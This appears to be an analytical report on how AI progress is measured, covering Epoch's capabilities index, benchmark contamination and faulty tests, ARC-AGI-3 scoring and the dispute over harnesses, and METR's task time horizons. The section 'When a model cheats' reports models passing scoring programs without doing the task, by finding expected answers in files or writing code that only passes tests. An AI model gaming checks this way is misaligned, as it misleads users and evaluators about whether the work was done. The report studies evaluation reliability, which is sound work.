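| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | – | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | – | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
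| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted a line with one bend to the best score at each date between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit rises by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. When Epoch repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data, the middle 90% of results put the later rate at 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the bend between March 2023 and August 2024. The acceleration is therefore better established than its size or date. Epoch did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, so the change may have been gradual.

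The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a later analysis, with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI separated reasoning models from other models. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. This supports the idea that reasoning caused the acceleration, but developers also changed their training data and budgets in those years.

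In September 2026, Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. That is 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, or about 16 points a year. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models predicted 165 for that date, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171, so Astra continued that trend.

The newest record is above the trend. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. Extending the trend line from before Astra gives about 168 for mid-November, with 174 at the top of the 90% interval. One model is weak evidence of another acceleration, especially because Epoch has changed its method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Part of a jump between scores from different versions could come from the change in method, so a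 fair comparison needs both models scored on the same version.

### What a point on the scale means

On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The index converts this gap of 0.84 units to 20 points, so one point equals roughly 0.04 units. How much a one-point gain raises a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope. A score of 50% would rise to about 51% with a slope of 1 and to about 55% with a slope of 5.

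The scale also has no natural zero. Epoch could add 1,000 to every score without affecting any prediction, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a model at 150 is not 20% more capable than one at 125. Under the formula, each extra point multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers on a given benchmark by the same amount, wherever the model starts. This provides the even steps that a claim of steady growth requires, as long as the S-shaped curve describes the benchmarks well. Even so, ten points at the top of the scale may not be as useful to an employer as ten points lower down.

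The index also has no mark for an educated adult or for AGI, so the trend is evidence that models are improving, but not that any model has reached either level. We couldn't tell from a forecast that some model will reach 200 whether that model could run a shop or learn a new job.

### How benchmarks wear out

An index needs benchmarks that are hard enough for the newest models, and these do not last long. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In July 2025, the best score on the 50 original Tier 4 problems was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

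These two scores, 14 months apart, come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction cannot explain most of the increase. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been only about 9% on the remaining problems. Calculating the exact gain would require running the early models on the corrected set.

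SWE-bench Verified became less useful for a different reason. It consists of real programming problems from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code changes pass a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a perfect programmer might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. An OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, found many faulty tasks as well.

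Faulty tests and leaked answers can make each other harder to detect. A test may reject every correct solution except the one its author had in mind, and a model that has memorised that solution will pass. As scores approach or exceed what a perfect programmer could reach without seeing the answers, memorisation becomes a more likely explanation than skill.

### How these faults affect an index

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises the model's score and therefore its estimated capability. Suppose contamination raises a score from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 4. If that were the model's only benchmark, it would gain about 2.4 points on the index, equal to two months of progress at 14 points a year. If the model has ten equally informative scores, it gains only about a quarter of a point.

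How contamination affects the trend depends on whether it changes over time. If every model has seen the same share of the answers, the benchmark mostly looks easier than it is, and the gaps between models change little. But copies of a public benchmark tend to accumulate online, so later models may have seen more of the answers than earlier ones. In that case, the index rises faster than capability. Replacing old benchmarks with private ones limits the problem, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* has to keep saturated public tests such as GSM8K and MMLU to extend the series back in time.

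Faulty items can have the opposite effect, making progress appear to slow in the index. The formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model would score 100%, but models may get stuck at 84% because the remaining items are wrong. Correcting those items then raises scores suddenly, although the models' abilities have not changed.

Small errors matter most near the top of a benchmark. With a slope of 4, going from 50% to 52% implies a gain of about half a point on the index, while going from 96% to 98% implies about four points. A perfect score would imply infinite capability, because the curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. The original method reduces this problem by giving little weight to scores on the flat ends of the curve when a model has other results. The new version may be more sensitive to these scores. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100%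 scores are clipped*, argues that its results depend on how the analyst treats perfect scores, which become more common as benchmarks saturate.

New benchmarks cause the reverse problem. When almost every model fails, the scores fall on the flat bottom of the curve and provide little information about the test's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, so the first models to do well on them may be rated too highly until more results arrive. Epoch's intervals reflect some of this uncertainty. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide, compared with less than three for o1.

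The choice of tasks may be a larger problem for the trend than faulty questions, because benchmarks and reinforcement learning both favour answers that a computer can check. Epoch notes that the 2024 acceleration coincided with an increasing focus on reinforcement learning, so the index may have accelerated more than AI progress in negotiating, teaching or managing projects. More mathematics and programming benchmarks would make the estimate more precise but would not resolve this doubt. Resolving it would require comparable results over time on work that people have to judge.

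## Tests on tasks the system has not seen

A model may have been trained on the questions in an ordinary benchmark, or on similar ones, so the claim of breadth needs evidence from unfamiliar tasks. A model that has only memorised answers can do well on the questions it has seen and still fail new ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* sets the stricter condition that a system must adapt to problems its developers did not anticipate. Otherwise the developers could work out solutions in advance and build them into the system.

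Tasks differ in how new they are to a system. A task can have new numbers, a new combination of known rules, or rules that were not in the system's training data. Outsiders seldom know what a company trained its model on, so they can rarely be sure how new a task is.

### A puzzle and a game

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) use puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) includes a typical rule, which is to remove everything except the largest shape. Suppose the first input has a red block of nine cells and two blue blocks of four, and only the red block remains in the output. The rule could be "keep red" or "keep the largest". In the second example, a blue block of twelve cells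 remains and a red block of five disappears, which rules out "keep red". The test-taker then has to draw the correct output for a grid of green, yellow and grey shapes.

The rule changes from one puzzle to the next. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of the test, reports that people take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires more steps of reasoning.

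ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object they control or what counts as winning. The model's instructions tell it only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to submit a move.

One of these games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to experiment to learn which shape the keys move, where to take it and how to deal with the guards. In one test, ARC Prize let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote a program to navigate the tu93 maze and added others to handle combat, predict the patrols and compare its predictions with what happened.

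The designers kept out words, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a system needs, as well as whether it wins. A player who has to try everything uses many actions, while one who quickly understands the rules uses few. The score for one level is:

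S = [min(1.15, h ÷ a)]²

- S is the level score, which is zero if the system does not complete the level.
- h is the number of actions in the human baseline.
- a is the number of actions the system took.
- 1.15 is a cap, so that a system that finds a shortcut on one level can't make up for failure on many others.

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap, which would allow a level to score 132%, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. The difference has little effect because no game can score more than 100%.

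The score for a whole game gives more weight to later levels:

E = min(W ÷ T, Σ w × S ÷ T)

- E is the score for the game.
- w is the weight of a level, equal to its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1.
- T is the sum of the weights of all the levels, which is 15 in a game with five levels.
- W is the sum of the weights of the levels the system completed.

The benchmark score is the average of E over all the games. Suppose a system completes four of a game's five levels:

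| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 4.42, so the system scores 4.42 ÷ 15, or about 29%. This is below the 67% limit for completing the first four levels, so the limit has no effect.

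Very different performances can earn the same score. A system could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on most levels and failing the rest. Very low scores are easier to interpret. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, so any completed level earns at least about 4%. A system that averages 0.5% must have left almost every level unfinished.

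For the human baseline, ten members of the public played each game for the first time. On each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If two people are in the middle, it uses the higher of their counts, so the baseline is the third-best result when four or five people complete the level. The original baseline was stricter. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that it was the second-best result of the ten players, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25%. The revised paper gives that model 0.50%.

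ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten players given each game completed it, so a typical person might fail many of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but an average well below 100% is plausible because the baseline excludes everyone who failed the level. The designers also reworked games that too few people could solve, so the results do not show how well people handle unfamiliar games in general.

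### The rise in scores

In the table below, the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface.

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | – |
| Late 2025 | 24% (best competition entry) | – |
| March 2026 | – | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
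| September 2026 | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |

ARC Prize verified the July scores, which it reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), while the 95.0% is from OpenAI's own table. The competition entry was a small specialised system, so the jump from 24% to 90.4% does not measure progress in any one kind of model. Even so, the best score rose from almost nothing to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in 14 months, and from under 1% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months.

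AI systems improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3 within months of its release. When the test was new, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores probably did not come from the standard harness, since Astra had already reached 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning.

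ARC-AGI-3 no longer separates the best models under those conditions, but it still separates weaker ones. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.81% on the games. Skill at the puzzles evidently carries over poorly to the games, at least in these models.

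### The dispute over the harness

The standard harness lets a model keep its own notes but discards its private reasoning after each move. In July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, OpenAI objected that this forced the model to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both changes, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

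Some coverage compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored. The two scores came from different games and different harnesses. OpenAI's figure is for the public games, while the official scores are for a semi-private set that ARC Prize made harder. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with both the standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. It repeated the test at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering.

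| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest effort setting, "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than the model's score at maximum effort with the standard harness. At "none" there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so compaction may explain much of the gain. This comparison can't confirm that, because the adapter changes both compaction and the preservation of hidden reasoning.

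The best argument for the standard harness is that it keeps conditions the same for every company's model. Evaluators can also read its notes, unlike the hidden state that the adapter preserves. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test memory, among other abilities, so choosing what to write down is arguably part of the task. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

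The case for the adapter is that the human players did not have to forget their thoughts after every move, and that its settings are close to those customers use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied to OpenAI that a harness is unacceptable if it is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, even if they differ between companies, provided that the tester reports the settings and the cost.

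An earlier experiment showed that a harness built for particular games can fail on others. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness after studying three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on others. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness used a strategy that worked only where the game suited it. The Provider Adapter contains no such strategy, and it helped Astra across a set of games that ARC Prize had not made public.

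The 99.9% figure is therefore the fairer measure of whether Astra, as a complete product, can learn these games in as few moves as people do. The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparisons between companies or over time, because the harness stays the same. Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledged that it had made this comparison without a warning.

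### What action efficiency leaves out

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But *ARC-AGI-3* states that the score counts only moves in the game, not reasoning steps inside the model, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes internal computation as "zero-cost" under this rule. A model can consider thousands of possible moves before making one, while people think ahead much more slowly.

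People were much cheaper than the system in this test, though computing prices may fall. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

The ARC-AGI-3 score also does not adjust for what a system learned before the game began, although Chollet's definition of intelligence does. A model trained on thousands of similar games gets the same credit for a 20-move solution as one that has never seen such a game. The benchmark can measure learning efficiency only if the private games are new to every model, which depends on how developers trained the models.

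### How new the tasks still are

ARC Prize thinks that training, whether by accident or by design, has already made ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 weaker tests. A developer could train for the private test puzzles without seeing them, by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle might closely resemble one the model had practised.

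ARC Prize's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its reasoning, it nevertheless called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had trained on material about ARC-AGI, but not that this training produced its high score. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so almost any large collection of web text would include some.

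Specialised systems provide stronger evidence that a good ARC-AGI score does not require general ability. Cognizant, a technology company, reports that a model with only 75 million parameters, trained on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The same approach reached about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program that searches for rules, with no neural network, and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles. Neither system can hold a conversation or write a contract. A high score is better evidence of general ability when it comes from a general-purpose model whose developer did not prepare it for the test.

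ARC Prize responded to this problem by making the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, with few rules in common. This makes practice on the public games less useful. But developers have known the format since ARC Prize released a preview in the summer of 2025, and they can make their own games in the same style.

The suspicion that the model had practised on similar games arose when Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning and noted that the model had begun translating games into algebra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and has not explained the gain. Both explanations could be true, since practice on similar games could have taught the model to reason better about them. To support the claim of breadth,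 the improvement would have to extend to other kinds of games.

### Small changes to familiar problems

Researchers can also test whether a system relies on practice by changing a familiar problem in a way that should make no difference to someone who understands it. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school arithmetic questions from GSM8K into templates and generated versions with new names and numbers. Most of the models tested did worse on the new versions. Another test added irrelevant remarks to the questions. For example, a question about the number of kiwis someone had picked mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. The worst-affected models lost about 65% of their accuracy on this test.

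Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. If a model answers 90% of such questions correctly, its score will typically vary by about three points from one set of 100 to another. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Neither chance nor harder arithmetic explains the effect of the irrelevant detail about kiwis, although schoolchildren also tend to assume that every number in a question matters.

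In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles that can require long sequences of moves, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed as the number of discs grew, even when the researchers supplied the method. In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that the long solutions exceeded the models' output limits and that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle in the study were impossible to solve. He also reported that models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi.

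The objection about output limits is strong for 20 discs, which take over a million moves, but weaker for 10 discs, which take 1,023. Even with 10 discs, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only about a 36% chance of writing all 1,023 without an error. A wrong answer could therefore come from a rare slip rather than a failure to understand the puzzle, though it would still matter to anyone who needed the complete list.

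These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Guanghan Ning's Witness, a newer private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, varies how familiar the rules are. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and that its lead over the earlier Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

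Ning thinks the pattern fits training on that type of game, though we cannot tell from the benchmark what Anthropic trained the model on. The model knew the hidden rules before its first move, which suggests that it recognised the puzzle rather than worked it out. The worse result on the unfamiliar combination is weaker evidence, because a single game can go badly by chance. Changing the rules of many games one at a time and running the same models on both versions would give more convincing evidence. The Witness results are also for Opus 5, and later models may do better.

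### Why ARC Prize does not treat saturation as AGI

When ARC Prize published Astra's scores, it called them meaningful progress towards generalisation and "a noticeable step-function change", but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A person starting a new job can't rely on any of this. The instructions may be unclear, colleagues may change their minds, and there is no automatic signal that a task is complete.

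ARC Prize (2025) had earlier proposed that AGI will exist when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. By that standard, saturating one benchmark removes only one group of such tasks, and the search for others continues. ARC Prize described success on ARC-AGI-3 as something an AGI should manage, not as proof of AGI, so a sceptic could not fairly complain that it introduces a harder test whenever a model passes the old one. A practical weakness of the standard is that people may fail to find such tasks even though they exist.

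ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Case and Danger refer to an ARC-AGI-4 devoted to innovation. Such a test could not use ARC-AGI-3's scoring method, which depends on a known goal and a count of the moves people needed to reach it, so evaluators would have to judge whether an invention was any good.

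## How long a task AI can complete

ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a system makes in a game. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs to do them, a unit that also works outside games. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's 2025 summary of the paper, length matters because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

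A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The model may finish them in minutes, and METR's calculation ignores how long the model takes.

### How METR measures a horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), a suite of 228 tasks, most of them related to software:

1. METR writes instructions for each task and a program that scores the result. The tasks range from looking up a fact to implementing a function or training a classifier.
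2. Software engineers attempt the task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.
3. The model attempts the same task several times without help, and the program marks each run as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
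5. The points where the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the two time horizons.

METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. The human timings also exclude everyone who failed. A model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks may therefore be closer to the engineers' performance than it sounds, because some of them failed too.

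The curve is logistic, the same S-shape that Epoch's index uses, with the length of a task in place of the difficulty of a benchmark:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = β × (ln H − ln t)

- P is the model's chance of completing a task, so P ÷ (1 − P) is the odds of success.
- t is the length of the task in human time.
- H is the 50% time horizon. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even.
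- β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- ln is the natural logarithm. METR uses logarithms to base 2, which changes the value of β but not the curve.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

On the original suite, TH1.0, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers determine the whole curve. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, so the slope β is ln 4 ÷ ln(289 ÷ 27), or about 0.585. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a third.

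| Task length for a person | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

METR reported only the 50% and 80% points. The other rows are calculated from the formula, and the most extreme ones deserve little trust. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says the logistic fit is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks. This tends to flatten the slope, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable fits reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increase the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

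If both of those limits applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% and 80% horizons would be 188 and 54 minutes. A logistic curve through those points gives about a 6% chance of success on a 40-hour task, down from 22%, and a 99% horizon of three minutes, up from seven seconds. The 50% horizon changes much less than these two estimates, which is a good reason for METR to make it the headline figure.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. He is right that most employers would want a higher rate than 50%. But a 99% horizon is very hard to measure, because if the scoring program for one task in a hundred is broken, even a model that solves every task would score only 99%.

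### What 50% success looks like in practice

A 50% success rate could mean that the model has an even chance at every task of that length, or that it nearly always completes half of the tasks and nearly always fails the other half. For a user, a second attempt raises the chance of success to 75% in the first case but hardly helps in the second.

The truth is closer to the second case. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by model and task, then measured how often the runs in a group either all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent and success depended only on task length, this would happen in about 60% of groups. It happened in 83%. Two tasks of the same length can evidently differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

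This also limits what the curve can show about compounding errors. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but METR found 27. A mixture of easy and hard tasks at each length would widen the gap between the two horizons, even if the risk within each task were constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's records of individual runs, argues that horizon curves cannot identify the risk of failure within a task, and that doing so requires repeated runs of the same task.

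### The series and its doubling times

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, TH1.0 covers models from 2019 to November 2025, and TH1.1 applies the same method to a larger suite. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks at least eight hours long rose from 14 to 31.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds | TH1.0 |
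| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes | TH1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | TH1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | TH1.1 |

Most of the rounded figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Opus 4.5 also has a TH1.1 result of 5 hours 20 minutes, from the table METR (2026) published with the new suite in January.

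The doubling time is the time in which the horizon doubles if it grows exponentially. It depends heavily on the starting date.

| Period | Suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1.0 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2019 to January 2026 | TH1.1, with TH1.0 for the oldest models | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to January 2026 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 to January 2026 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

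In March 2026, METR then corrected a modelling error, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This has little effect on the trend. Lowering the horizon at the end of a two-year period by 20% would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 93.

Like Epoch's index, the calculation does not use release dates, so the growth comes from the results. METR says that the horizons from the new suite generally lie within the confidence intervals of the old ones, but this agreement provides less confirmation than it seems to. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* counts 155 tasks that appear in both suites and warns against treating the suites as independent replications.

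In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR's human baseline, calling its engineers an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". If the engineers took twice as long as a specialist would on every task, METR would have overstated every model's horizon by a factor of two, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error varied with task length, for example because the engineers were especially slow at long tasks in areas they didn't know.

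### Why the newest horizons are so uncertain

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR calls the measurement "extremely noisy." The range covers 3.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. Lee points out that nobody can tell from this result whether progress sped up in early 2026 or the estimate was too high.

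The main cause is a shortage of tasks that the model sometimes fails. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 98% of attempts at the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, and 94% at tasks of about 16 minutes to an hour. Given the model's success on the longer group, the shorter group adds almost no information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Finding that length requires much longer tasks, and the suite has few of them. A February 2026 progress report by METR (2026) described TH1.1 as already nearly saturated.

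A model's measured horizon can depend heavily on the subject matter of a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 tasks in the decisive range of the original suite, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. A developer could raise its score by training on machine learning and cybersecurity problems, which were common in that range. Opus 4.6 may be an example. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR's note on modelling assumptions reports that excluding them makes little difference for most models but cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to roughly seven hours. TheRE-Bench tasks, which involve machine learning research, account for most of the drop because the model did so well on them. This could be a sign of contamination, or the model could be unusually good at that kind of work.

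METR therefore treats measurements above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable. The figure of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower limit, so it can't show whether the model was on the trend or far above it.

### When a model cheats

Another problem is that a model can sometimes satisfy an automatic scoring program without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer in a file or writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated were counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes.

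The range can be this wide because the curve is shallow. With the slope for Opus 4.5, for example, a model that completes 55% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11.3 hours, while one that completes 89% has a horizon of about 270 hours. Scoring about a third of the runs differently would be enough to multiply the horizon by 24. The 270-hour figure is also an extrapolation, since the longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours.

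The lower figure is the better guide for someone who wants the work done, because a program that only appears to work is a failure. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR did not regard the June figures as robust.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the horizon by ten. The two rises represent equal gains in ability only if difficulty increases evenly with the logarithm of task length, as METR's straight-line formula assumes.

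Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with the public results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, much as Epoch's index does with benchmarks. They then fitted a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, to how difficulty changes with task length.

The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a 25-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, which is almost four doublings in length. Moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain, although it is only a little over three doublings.

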